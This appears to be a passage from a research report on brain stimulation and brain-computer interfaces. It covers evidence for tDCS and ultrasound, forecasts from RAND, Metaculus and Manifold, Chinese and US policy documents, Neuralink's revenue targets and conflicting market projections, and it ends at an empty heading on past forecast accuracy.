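Reviews of the evidence disagree. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies in which healthy adults received a single session of tDCS. They ran 59 analyses of different mental abilities and found no significant effect in any, although many of the analyses combined only a few small studies. In 2016 Lorenzo Mancuso and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on tDCS and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. Stimulating the left front of the brain during memory training had a small benefit. Stimulation without training also seemed to help, but that effect was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals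 to favor positive results.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In 2018, Bianca Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled studies of language and mathematics and found an effect size of d = 0.71 when people received electrical stimulation while learning, but only 0.21 when they received it during the test. A 2023 meta-analysis of tACS by Shrey Grover and colleagues covered 102 studies with 2,893 people, including older people and patients, and found modest to moderate gains in memory, attention and other abilities. In 2019, Lysianne Beynel and colleagues combined 126 studies in which people received repeated TMS pulses during a task. The faster pulse rates made performance less accurate, and no setting improved it.

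Kristina Horne and colleagues (2021) ran one of the stricter tests of electrical stimulation with training. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the study based on its design, before the results were known. They assigned 133 healthy older adults to four groups, who trained on a decision-making task for five days. The data favoured the conclusion that tDCS added nothing to the training, and the gains did not carry over to other tasks. By contrast, Grover and colleagues (2022) reported that 20 minutes of tACS on four consecutive days improved recall of word lists for at least a month, in experiments with 150 older adults.

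Sample size accounts for much of the confusion. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study that compares two separate groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations requires about 33 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 400. Horne's groups were about the right size to detect the larger effect but could have missed the smaller one. Many stimulation studies are smaller still. When a small study finds a significant result for a weak effect, chance has usually inflated the estimate, and a meta-analysis of such studies will also overestimate the effect. People also differ in skull thickness and cortical folding, so the same device setting delivers a different dose to each brain.

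This evidence suggests that scalp stimulation may give healthy people a small benefit, mainly when they combine it with training, but nobody has shown it to be reliable enough for a buyer to count on. The evidence also doesn't apply to most consumer stimulators, which CFG notes act on nerves outside the brain, such as the vagus nerve, to influence mood or concentration.

### Ultrasound and Merge Labs

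Ultrasound can both stimulate the brain and record from it. To stimulate it, many emitters send waves that meet at one point, which can be deep in the brain, where scalp currents and magnetic coils cannot act precisely. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) describes this as a new treatment option for neurological and psychiatric disorders. Devices that combine stimulation with recording are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026), and the safety of long-term exposure is unclear.

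Functional ultrasound records brain activity indirectly, through blood flow. Active neurons receive more blood, red blood cells scatter the sound waves, and a computer maps the flow from the echoes. Zhang gives a resolution of about 0.1 millimetres, far finer than EEG. But blood flow responds 1 to 2 seconds after the neurons do, so a cursor controlled this way would lag behind the user's intention.

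The skull is the other obstacle. The finest detail that ordinary ultrasound can show is about one wavelength:

λ = c / f

c is the speed of sound in tissue, about 1,540 metres per second, and f is the frequency. At 15 megahertz the wavelength is 0.1 millimetres. Bone absorbs high frequencies most strongly, so a device outside the head has to use lower ones. At 2 megahertz the wavelength is nearly 0.8 millimetres. Mineault notes that researchers have therefore demonstrated functional ultrasound in people during brain surgery, and in a patient whose surgeon had replaced part of the skull with a material that lets sound through.

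Two young companies are trying to observe the brain through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. The company infused tiny gas bubbles into the person's bloodstream for four minutes because bubbles reflect sound far better than blood cells do. In this work, Aleph mapped vessels but did not decode brain activity, and it still has to achieve imaging without bubbles. Bridge Neurotech, which announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026, is recruiting healthy adults for its first human study. They will do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). The study also accepts people with certain skull implants, which should help the company measure how much signal the bone removes.

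Merge Labs has much more money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a co-founder, and the founders see neural devices as a way of bringing people closer to AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites reports that put its first funding round at $250 million or $252 million. Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026) reports that OpenAI invested the most, at a valuation of $850 million. Neurotech Reports' *Funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes* lists $650 million for Neuralink's June 2025 round and $286.3 million for BrainCo, a Chinese maker of wearable devices.

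Merge plans to put proteins into neurons that change how the cells respond to ultrasound when they are active. Its device could then detect neural activity more directly, without the delay and imprecision of measuring blood flow. The company has not explained how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* presumes that it would take gene therapy, and adds that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years. Merge is one of the best-funded attempts to make implants unnecessary, but it intends to start with patients, and its first device might itself be an implant that sits on the dura, under the skull.

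## What do expert surveys and forecasting platforms predict?

Most forecasts of when healthy people will get brain implants come from forecasting platforms, websites that collect and combine many people's probability estimates. Experts do not seem to have been surveyed on the same question. The closest survey, *Neurosurgical Team Acceptability of Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Williams, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2022), covered the attitudes of neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and operating-room nurses to different uses of implants, but not when they expected those uses to arrive. The largest recent expert survey that does give dates is about EEG.

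### Approval for able-bodied people by 2030

The most clearly defined forecast is *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface (BCI)* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research organisation RAND. It covers approval "with indications for use in able-bodied individuals" by 31 December 2030. The initiative took forecasts from 23 January to 11 February 2025, and the crowd's final forecast was a 6% probability of approval.

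RAND's resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened, require a device with parts implanted in or on the brain, so an EEG headset would not count. The FDA must not limit the device's use to temporary, investigational, humanitarian or specific medical purposes. The approval documents must also say that able-bodied people, defined as those without a severe injury or neurological disorder, can use it. An implant for depression would not count even if its users had no neurological disorder, because the approval would name a medical purpose.

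RAND's criteria also exclude off-label use and healthy volunteers in trials. Neuralink's president plans to begin implanting chips in able-bodied people by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology,'* but RAND's answer could still be "no" if the company did so.

RAND's forecasters gave their 6% estimate 21 months before Neuralink announced its pivotal trial, LINK, but that news probably should not raise the estimate. LINK is for people with ALS, so a company would still have to test an implant in healthy volunteers, apply for approval and receive it within the remaining four years. If anything, 6% looks too high.

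### Neuralink and "general consumers"

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over time, and the site combines the curves. Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell and implant* (2020) concerns permission to put a device into "general consumers". By December 2024, 83 people had made a forecast. Their combined curve gave a 25% chance of permission by mid-June 2029, 50% by January 2034 and 75% by mid-August 2047. It gave about a 23% chance that permission would come after 2049 or never.

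The median has moved little since. In September 2025, Metaculus showed a median of October 2034 from 86 forecasters. By November it was back to February 2034, according to the list of similar questions beside Jgalt's *When will Neuralink first implant a brain-machine interface device* (2022), a Metaculus question that has since resolved. There were still 86 forecasters, so the eight-month shift came from existing forecasters changing their minds or from the way the site weights their answers. The date by which forecasters expected a 75% chance moved further, from August 2047 to January 2042.

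A chance of approval by the end of 2030 can be estimated from the December 2024 curve. That date is about 18.5 months into the 55 months between the 25% point and the 50% point. If the probability rises evenly in between:

P(by end of 2030) ≈ 25% + 25% × (18.5 / 55) ≈ 33%

This is more than five times RAND's 6%.

### Why the two forecasts disagree

RAND's probability is lower than the one from Metaculus, but on a plain reading it should be at least as high, because the RAND question covers every company and the Metaculus question covers only Neuralink. If the FDA let Neuralink sell implants to healthy consumers, the RAND event would almost certainly have happened too, whereas approval of a rival's device would count only for RAND. News cannot explain the gap, because Metaculus still showed the same curve in early 2025, around the time RAND was collecting forecasts.

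Wording probably explains most of the difference. "General consumers" could mean healthy members of the public, or anyone who gets the device outside a trial, including patients. If it includes patients, ordinary medical approval would count, and a one-in-three chance by the end of 2030 is reasonable because Neuralink might apply in late 2029 or earlier. RAND's question can't be read that way. RAND also reminded forecasters in its background text that implants would probably fall into the FDA's highest risk class and need rigorous trials.

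The two platforms also collect answers differently. RAND's forecasters gave a probability for one deadline, while Metaculus forecasters draw a curve across three decades. Metaculus forecasters may think mainly about the middle of the curve, so few of them may have checked the resulting 33% for 2030.

The forecasters probably differ too. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and a question about Neuralink is likely to attract those who follow the company and expect it to succeed. Some may have entered a forecast in 2020 and never updated it. RAND's question belonged to a series on biotechnology, which may have drawn people with a more general interest.

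Forecasters in both groups had little incentive to be accurate. RAND announced in advance that it would not score its question. Metaculus does score forecasts, but its question stays open until January 2050 if Neuralink never gets permission.

### How much an unscored forecast is worth

Scoring matters because it rewards people for reporting what they believe. A common rule is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

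Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For someone who believes the chance is 6%, reporting 6% gives an expected score of 0.056, and reporting 33% gives 0.129. A scored contest would therefore penalize the exaggeration, but an unscored one would not.

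The scoring rule gives forecasters much less incentive to be accurate about small probabilities. A person who believes the chance is 1% expects a score of 0.0099 if they say 1% and 0.0124 if they say 6%. The difference is so small that even a scored contest would give them little reason to think harder. RAND's 6% is good evidence that its forecasters thought approval unlikely, but not that the chance is 6% rather than 1%.

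The number of forecasters matters as well. Metaculus' *When will Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI) reach smartphone-level market penetration?* (2024) has a median of April 2066, with the middle half of the probability between January 2046 and 2094. Only five people have made a forecast. Suppose they were a random sample of everyone who uses the site. The chance that all five would fall on the same side of the site-wide median is:

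2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%

With five forecasters, the range from the earliest answer to the latest has about a 94% chance of including the site-wide median. With 86 forecasters, the range from the 34th answer to the 53rd is enough. Both ranges understate the uncertainty, because they treat the forecasters as a random sample when in fact they choose whether to take part.

The smartphone question has other problems. Its title does not say that the interface must be implanted, so EEG earphones might count, and perhaps even Meta's wristband. "Smartphone-level" could refer to one rich country or to the whole world. Metaculus will stop taking forecasts at the end of 2039, decades before the median date, and has scheduled the final settlement for 2240. The 2066 figure reflects the view of a handful of interested people that mass use will take decades, which is what one would expect from the state of the technology,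 but it is not a basis for choosing between 2050 and 2080.

*When will Elon Musk have any device, such as a brain-machine interface* (2019), a Metaculus question with 169 forecasters, comes closer to predicting the first implant in a healthy person. It covers any device that surgeons implant in the brain of Musk, Neuralink's founder. In November 2025 the median forecast was August 2036, with a quarter of the probability before late July 2030 and more than a quarter after 2040. But a medical implant, such as a stimulator for Parkinson's disease, would also count, and Musk will be 65 in 2036. His decision is also weak evidence about anyone else's, since a volunteer could have an implant years before he does, or he could never agree to one.

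### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share that pays 1 and costs 0.64 implies a 64% probability. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. In December 2025, a list of implant questions on Manifold's *What Percent of The BCI Market Will Neuralink have in 2040?* showed a 64% chance that people without a disability would be able to get a Neuralink implant in the United States by 2035. The Metaculus curve from a month earlier implies about 56% by the end of 2035, so the two sites roughly agree. They may have similar users, though, and "available" is as vague as "consumers".

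Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price on a question that won't resolve for years. Suppose the market price implies a 64% chance and a trader thinks the true chance is 40%. A share in "no" costs 0.36 and pays 1 if the event doesn't happen, so the trader expects a gain of 67%. Over nine or ten years, that is 5% to 6% a year, in play money. The trader can usually do better on questions that resolve within months.

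In December 2025, Manifold traders gave a 51% chance that more than 200 people would have a Neuralink implant by August 2027. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally on a fan site, lists 3 people who received one in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The company had reached about 30 by November 2026, so to pass 200 by August 2027 it would have to operate on almost 20 people a month, more than it did in all of 2025. The pivotal trial will speed up implantation, but 51% now looks far too high.

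Forecasting platforms count Neuralink recipients differently. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade with real money, counts each person once, however many devices they receive, under the rules of a contract with a threshold of 25 recipients, which the company has since passed. People whose implant failed or was removed still count, as do those who have died, so the total can never fall. Operations that surgeons abandon before placing the device do not count. Manifold's question on Neuralink's market share counts only living patients. Its title refers to 2040, but its text refers to 2035. Its 11 traders were split, with 42% on a share of 20% or less and 47% on a share above 60%.

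The table compares what the main questions would count.

| Event | Forecast | Kind of event | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approves an implant for able-bodied people by the end of 2030 | 6% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, February 2025) | Approval for healthy people | Little, apart from how severe an injury has to be |
| FDA lets Neuralink sell to "general consumers" | Median February 2034 (Metaculus, November 2025) | Approval for patients or for healthy people | Whether patients are consumers |
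| Musk has a device in his brain | Median August 2036 (Metaculus, November 2025) | Possibly the first implant in a healthy person | Whether the reason is medical |
| BCIs reach smartphone-level use | Median April 2066 (Metaculus, September 2025) | Purchase by many | Worn or implanted, what share of people, which country |
| Neuralink is available to people without a disability in the US by 2035 | 64% (Manifold, December 2025) | Approval for healthy people, or less | Whether a trial or off-label use is enough |
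| Neuralink releases a mass-market implant by 2030 | 25% (Manifold, December 2025) | Approval for healthy people, or purchase by many | How many sales make a mass market |
| At least 100,000 people in the US have implanted BCIs by 2040 | 52% (Manifold, December 2025) | A total that could consist entirely of patients | Whether implants that mainly stimulate count |

The last forecast is bold if it refers only to implants that decode brain activity. Even if all of the 120 to 160 people who have ever had one were alive and living in the United States, the number would have to grow by roughly 60% a year through 2040. If the person settling the question also counted stimulators that respond to brain signals, the starting number would be much higher.

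Some question titles are too vague to establish what would make a forecast correct. Manifold traders gave Neuralink a 69% chance of enabling "telepathy" by 2030, while the 32 people forecasting on Metaculus gave humanity only a 60% chance by 2050. Neuralink already calls its implant Telepathy, so a lenient judge could resolve the Manifold question as "yes" based on the name alone. On another Manifold question, traders gave a 48% chance that Neuralink would exceed a combined input and output rate of a million bits per second by 2030. ElonX lists a best cursor-control result of 10.39 bits per second, about 100,000 times lower. But if raw recordings count, Harrell's 256 electrodes already produce 7.7 million measurements a second, each containing at least one bit.

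Manifold's *10. Brain-computer interfaces transition to mainstream technology, Neuralink position in lead shakier* stood at 47% for 2026. The market's creator took the prediction from Forbes columnist Rob Toews and promised to follow Toews' own verdict even if he disagreed with it. The rule is precise, but the 47% estimates how Toews will judge his own prediction rather than whether brain-computer interfaces will become mainstream.

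### What EEG researchers expect

*One hundred years of EEG for brain and behaviour research* (Mushtaq, Welke and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 515 people from 51 countries, with 6,685 years of experience between them. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for the EEG community to widely accept each of 36 possible milestones as achieved. The milestones ranged from ones the team considered critical to progress to ones it considered highly improbable, and the team ranked them by the median answer.

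The survey gives no probabilities because the team asked for dates. The University of Leeds' *Will EEG be able to read your dreams?* (2024) describes some of the results in words, and the ranking shows roughly where the others fall.

| Milestone for EEG | Place among 36, soonest first | Expected time from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Portable consumer devices widely available | 2 | A few years |
| Reliable real-time detection of seizures, tumours and similar abnormalities | 3 | 10–14 years |
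| Wide adoption in gaming and virtual reality | 11 | About 20 years |
| Main means of communication for people with severe paralysis | 21 | Within a generation |
| Consumer devices widely used to monitor and enhance mental performance | 24 | Within a generation |
| Wide use with smartphones and smartwatches | 28 | Later than the milestones above |
| Reading the content of dreams | 35 | More than 50 years |
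| Reading the content of long-term memories | 36 | More than 50 years |

Wide use of EEG for enhancement ranks well below gaming, so its median date should be no earlier than the mid-2040s. This forecast is about headsets and comes from people who know EEG well. If they are right, healthy people will not widely use EEG headsets to think better for about two decades, which leaves some room for implants if implants can improve thinking. The dates also fit the weak evidence so far for products that claim to measure focus.

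Researchers expect consumer EEG devices to be common long before they are very useful, and some market forecasts depend on that difference. On Manifold, *Will cheap, portable, general purpose non-invasive brain-computer interfaces be commercially available* stood at a 15% chance by 2030. Its creator had in mind a decoder that could interpret a wide range of thoughts. Cheap, portable headsets are already on sale, so the low probability reflects the "general purpose" condition.

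The survey's medians probably make progress look faster than the respondents as a group expect. People could skip a milestone if they felt too uncertain, and the share who answered ranged from 37% to 88%. For the milestone with the fewest answers, about 190 people gave a date and 325 did not. If most of those who skipped it thought it was very distant or would never happen, the median for the whole group would be much later than the published one. The University of Leeds notes that many of the experts dismissed reading dreams and memories as closer to science fiction.

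Most respondents worked at universities in North America or Europe, and few were clinicians or engineers who build the devices. The team recruited them partly through its own networks and device makers' mailing lists, so people who are optimistic about EEG may be overrepresented. However, Mushtaq and colleagues published the answers by type of respondent and plan to keep the survey open for five years, which will let others see whether the expected dates move back.

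Experts' answers depend on the wording as much as the platforms' forecasts do. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Games and an Opinion Survey* reports that, in a survey from around 2010, 72.4% of 145 researchers said BCIs for healthy users already existed or would within five years. Its own survey two years later offered "within 2 years" and "within 3 to 6 years" as separate choices. In that survey, 38% chose "now" or "within 2 years", and 71% chose one of those or "within 3 to 6 years". The review adds that some researchers count only systems for controlling a device as BCIs, so part of the disagreement was about what already existed.

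## What do government roadmaps, company plans and market projections say?

Governments, companies and market analysts also forecast dates for brain implants, but they have a stake in the outcome. A ministry can spend money to reach its own target, and a company may give a sales figure to attract investors. Most of the dates have not yet passed, so the best way to judge these forecasts is by how people made them.

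### GAO's ten-year scenario

GAO's outlook, published on 2 April 2026, covers three technologies that GAO considers about ten years from maturity: neural implants for augmentation, general-purpose robots, and systems that remove debris from orbit. GAO read journal articles and position papers, consulted its own specialists and interviewed 11 experts. If those experts were split evenly across the three technologies, fewer than four would have covered implants. GAO did not use the common method of counting how often a term appears in publications, which it thinks works better for technologies close to the market.

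GAO staff then used their collective judgement to write a scenario for each technology. The implant scenario assumes that consumers, workers and soldiers can all get implants, and describes consequences such as weaker privacy and hacked devices. GAO gives no probability for the scenario, so it is not a forecast that healthy people will have implants by 2036.

Flying drones and playing video games by thought are fairly close to how patients already control a cursor. Two of GAO's other ideas, learning new skills quickly and communicating directly between two brains, are much further from what patients do now.

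GAO names three advances that could shape these uses. Artificial intelligence can work out a user's intention in real time and shorten calibration. Soft, flexible electrodes can record in finer detail with less risk, and some no longer require open brain surgery. Wireless communication can replace cables to large external equipment. GAO describes all three mainly as improvements to devices that record. Teaching the brain a skill, or delivering another person's thought to it, would require stimulation that writes detailed information into the brain. GAO names no advance of that kind, so these two ideas have much less technical support than drone control.

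### China's targets for 2027 and 2030

Seven Chinese government bodies issued a plan for brain-computer interfaces in July 2025. The plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Implementation Opinions of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), is addressed to provincial authorities and state-owned companies, so it is an instruction rather than a prediction. It was made public on 7 August, according to Wang's *Guideline draws road map for BCI tech* (2025).

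The Chinese ministries aim to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies by 2027, set up a preliminary system of standards, and bring electrodes, chips and complete devices to "internationally advanced levels". By the same year they also want two or three industrial clusters and faster adoption of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in manufacturing, health care and consumer goods. Their goals for 2030 are two or three globally influential companies, a group of smaller specialised firms, and a place for China among the world's leaders.

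The ministries set numerical targets only for clusters and leading companies, and officials can decide which companies count as influential. The target for consumer goods covers BCIs in general, so it does not give a date for consumer use of implants. In 2024 non-invasive devices made up about 82% of the Chinese market, according to figures from the consultancy CCID in *China's Brain-Computer Interface Industry*. More headband sales could meet the target even if no healthy person received an implant.

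Local plans can be more ambitious than the national one. China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026) describes Neuro Space, a cluster of companies in Shanghai that opened in June 2025. Its roadmap calls for major breakthroughs and medical applications in 2027 and 2028. By 2030 it calls for five to ten products and ten industry leaders, which is more leading companies than the ministries expect from the whole country.

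China's medical regulator was one of the seven bodies behind the plan, and it approved the NEO implant eight months later. The plan may have helped NEO win approval, but the implant was in human trials well before the plan was issued.

CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research"* reports that Chinese researchers and their funders see cognitive augmentation as a primary goal. However, China's 2027 and 2030 targets do not include implants for healthy people.

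### What an American commission thinks is in the way

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises the US Congress, sees China's plan as a challenge to American leadership. In April 2026 it brought together experts from industry, venture capital, universities and government, and its staff then wrote NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). The paper came out in September and does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. The staff describe four kinds of bottleneck:

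- Coordination: at least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without shared milestones. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main public programme for this research, has fallen by about half in three years, and its authorisation expires in 2027. Researchers also face a shortage of monkeys for animal tests.
- Devices and surgery: many implants fail after the first year because the signal weakens or the battery life is short, and only certain hospitals can perform the operation.
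- Data: developers train decoders on small, separate datasets, and have no shared database that would show why some implants work better than others.
- Regulation and payment: the staff think the FDA's process cannot keep up with devices that change quickly, and Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, does not yet cover implanted BCIs.

Companies and venture capitalists gain from more public money and lighter rules, so a meeting that includes them may overstate funding and regulation as obstacles. Device failure is a more convincing bottleneck because companies have no reason to exaggerate it. The complaint that the FDA offers no clear path looks weaker since the agency allowed Neuralink's pivotal trial in November.

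The paper's figure for the chance of FDA approval is misleading for implants because it comes from an analysis of drug development, and implants go through different trials. The staff write that new treatments for neurological conditions have a 5.9% chance of approval once they enter the first phase of human trials, and take 11.1 years on average.

The staff mostly ask what delays products for patients. Solving all four problems would make implants cheaper to develop, more durable and easier to get, but would not give healthy people a reason to have surgery.

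### Soldiers as the first healthy users

Armed forces might have a reason to use neural implants for enhancement. Staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology imagine soldiers who control swarms of drones by thought. The US Government Accountability Office suggests that export controls could stop adversaries from using American implants to lengthen their soldiers' attention spans.

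*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019), a US Army report by Peter Emanuel and colleagues, presents the findings of a Defense Department study group that spent about a year assessing machines that join physically with the human body and their military effects over the following 30 years. The group judged four capabilities technically feasible by 2050 or earlier: enhanced vision, enhanced hearing, programmed control of muscles through a bodysuit, and direct enhancement of the brain for two-way data transfer. The last would let soldiers exchange information with unmanned vehicles and with one another. The group expected the spread of augmented people, in the armed forces and in the general population, to speed up after 2050.

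"Feasible by 2050" is a weaker claim than "in use by 2050", and the group gave no probability for either. Its expectation for the general population is still useful because the group took enhancement seriously but expected its wider spread to be 25 years away. This roughly matches the view of the few Metaculus forecasters who expect smartphone-level use of BCIs around 2066.

### Neuralink's plan for 2029 to 2031

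Neuralink's most detailed plan became public in July 2025, when Bloomberg reported on documents and a presentation for investors (summarised in Law, 2025, *Neuralink targets $1bn revenue by 2031*). The company planned three products: Telepathy for controlling computers, Blindsight for restoring vision, and Deep for tremor and Parkinson's disease. It expected US approval of Telepathy by 2029 and assumed that insurers would pay $50,000 per operation, an assumption it called conservative.

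Press accounts differ on Neuralink's target for 2031. Law writes that 20,000 people would have implants by then, while Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* gives 20,000 a year. The price fits the Reuters figure, since 20,000 operations at $50,000 each would bring in the $1 billion the company hoped to earn in one year.

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and more than 30 in November. It has therefore probably operated on 10 to 20 people in 2026. If N is that number, the yearly growth it needs to reach 20,000 operations in 2031 is:

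growth factor = (20,000 / N)^(1/5)

The annual growth factor is 4.0 with N = 20 and 4.6 with N = 10, so Neuralink would have to at least quadruple its annual number of operations five years in a row. The plan's milestones require even faster growth at the start.

| Year | Operations a year | Revenue | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–20 (estimate) | None from sales | – |
| 2029 | 2,000 | $100 million | 4.6 to 5.8 times a year from 2026 |
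| 2030 | 10,000 | $500 million | 5 times in one year |
| 2031 | 20,000 | $1 billion | 2 times in one year |

Until the FDA approves the device, every American recipient has to be in a trial. Fourfold annual growth from 20 operations in 2026 would mean about 80 in 2027 and 320 in 2028. If the trials are smaller than that, the company would have to go from perhaps a hundred operations a year to thousands as soon as it gets approval.

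Neuralink could get approval by 2029, but the schedule is tight. NSCEB puts the FDA's review of a new high-risk device at 12 to 18 months, so the company would have to apply in the second half of 2028, before participants in its pivotal trial could complete two years of follow-up. If it waits for the full two years and applies in late 2029, approval would come between late 2030 and mid-2031.

The 2030 figure also depends on Blindsight, which stimulates the visual cortex using input from a camera so that a blind person sees spots of light. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that Musk announced on 3 December 2026 that the first human operation was imminent, and adds that Neuralink has not registered a vision trial on the main US registry. Neuralink took 34 months to go from its first Telepathy patient to permission for a pivotal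 trial. At the same pace, a first Blindsight operation in December 2026 would lead to a pivotal trial in October 2029, so a commercial launch in 2030 looks out of reach.

Surgical capacity is another problem. The plan's five large clinics would each have to perform 4,000 operations a year, or 16 every working day. By comparison, the 200,000 people with stimulating implants represent an average of about 7,000 a year worldwide since 1997. Musk wants an almost fully automated operation, which would help. Demand may be less of a problem at first, because zhangguanghua reports a waiting list of more than 10,000 people. But people on the list haven't committed to surgery, and many may not be eligible.

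All three products in Neuralink's investor plan are medical, so meeting every target would not show how well implants would sell to healthy people.

Neuralink's goal for healthy people is separate and much smaller. In September 2025 its president, DJ Seo, told a conference in Seoul that someone "otherwise healthy" would get a Neuralink in "about three to four years". Taken literally, that means late 2028 to late 2029. Bloomberg's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported the goal as 2030 and described it as a step towards consumer technology.

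Michael Lawton, who heads the Barrow Neurological Institute, a partner in Neuralink's trials, was more cautious. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Sends Human Trial Data for Peer Review* (2025) quotes him as saying, a few weeks after Seo's speech, that Neuralink was still "a long way" from implanting healthy people. Both statements can be true, since a single healthy volunteer would fulfil Seo's prediction. This also makes his date more plausible than the sales targets.

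### Why market projections disagree

Market research firms advertise their BCI reports with a headline figure for future revenue, and these figures differ widely. The table compares IDTechEx's *Brain Computer Interfaces 2025-2045*, MarketsandMarkets' *Brain Computer Interface Market Size, Share & Trends*, Lucintel's *Brain Computer Interface Market Report* (2025) and Grand View Research's *Brain Computer Interface Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* with two reports from the catalogue of GII, a reseller, including *Global Brain Computer Interface Market to Reach US$3.1 Billion by 2030*.

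| Seller | Starting figure for the world market | Projection | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets | $262 million in 2024 | $506 million in 2029 | 14.1% |
| IDTechEx | About $320 million in 2025 (calculated) | $1.6 billion in 2045 | 8.4% |
| GII, first report | $1.7 billion in 2024 | $3.1 billion in 2030 | 10.3% |
| Lucintel | About $2.0 billion in 2024 (calculated) | $4.23 billion in 2030 | 13.0% |
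| GII, second report | $2.42 billion in 2024 | $5.14 billion in 2030 | 13.3% |
| Grand View Research | About $2.8 billion in 2025 (calculated) | $6.52 billion in 2030 | 18.2% |

The calculated figures come from running each projection backwards:

starting market = projected market / (1 + g)^n

IDTechEx projects a market of $1.6 billion in 2045. At its growth rate of 8.4% a year, that implies about $320 million in 2025. Grand View's figure is about nine times as large for 2025 and about fourteen times as large for 2030. Since most of the gap already exists in 2025, the two firms disagree mainly about how big the market was that year.

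IDTechEx's and Grand View's estimates of the current market can differ because they count different things. IDTechEx focuses on devices that decode neural signals to control something. Grand View's list of companies includes Medtronic, which makes deep brain stimulators, and Natus and Compumedics, which make EEG equipment for hospitals, but not Neuralink or Synchron. If Grand View counts even part of those companies' ordinary medical sales, its total will be far larger than IDTechEx's.

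The same problem is clearer in the $3.1 billion report, which projects $1.5 billion in sales of invasive BCIs in 2030 after growth of 11.6% a year. That implies about $780 million in 2024. The few dozen trial participants with decoding implants cannot account for that sum, so it probably comes mostly from stimulators. The CCID figures also conflict with the smaller estimates. They put the Chinese market at $446 million in 2024, 1.7 times the MarketsandMarkets figure for the whole world.

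Nobody checks these projections against later results, and the sellers have little to gain from caution, because companies looking for investors want to quote a large market. Readers have to pay to see the analysts' methods, and Grand View's report costs $5,950 to $8,950. GII's catalogue lists that report and the two others in the table. The three reports' figures for the same year are $3.1 billion, $5.14 billion and $6.52 billion.

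IDTechEx is more open about its method. Its analysts use past sales, company interviews, government incentives, prices and potential market size. They also use companies' production targets and growth expectations, which they moderate with their own judgement, so the forecast is not independent of plans like Neuralink's. Even so, IDTechEx's growth rate implies a world market of about $520 million in 2031, roughly half of what Neuralink hoped to earn alone.

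IDTechEx is also unusual in having a category for consumer sales of invasive devices. At Neuralink's assumed price of $50,000, IDTechEx's projected total of $1.6 billion in 2045 would pay for at most about 32,000 implant operations worldwide. Patients, headsets and research equipment will account for much of that revenue, so the projection implies at most a few thousand healthy customers a year at that price.

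The investment bank Morgan Stanley produced the largest figure, a total addressable market of $400 billion for implants in the United States. This is the revenue from selling one implant to every eligible patient. Podknife's *Mind Meets Machine in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the text of a Morgan Stanley podcast, gives 2.8 million patients in the early group and 6.8 million in a later one, which implies about $42,000 per patient. The bank expects actual sales to be far lower, at just under $1.5 billion by 2035, and to reach $1 billion a year only by 2041, ten years after Neuralink's target.

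People in the industry paid most attention to the larger number. Cavuoto writes in *Guarded Exuberance* that few recent events had affected neurotechnology investors and entrepreneurs so immediately. Several companies responded on social media, and one argued that the initial market would be even larger.

Longport's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Report*, an investor site's summary, puts the bank's revenue forecast at slightly more than $12 billion between 2030 and 2045, from just under 270,000 recipients at roughly $44,000 each. Those recipients would be about 2.8% of the people eligible. If annual sales rise evenly between 2036 and 2041, about 110,000 people would have received an implant by the end of 2040. Manifold's traders made a similar forecast, giving a 52% chance of at least 100,000 Americans with implanted BCIs by 2040, though some of them may have known the bank's figures.

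Morgan Stanley counts people with stroke, epilepsy and depression among those eligible for brain implants, but no healthy people. In the bank's *AI Brain Implant Shows Breakthrough Potential*, Ed Stanley, its head of thematic research in Europe, says implants could restore movement and sensation and "perhaps someday" enhance cognition.

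## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

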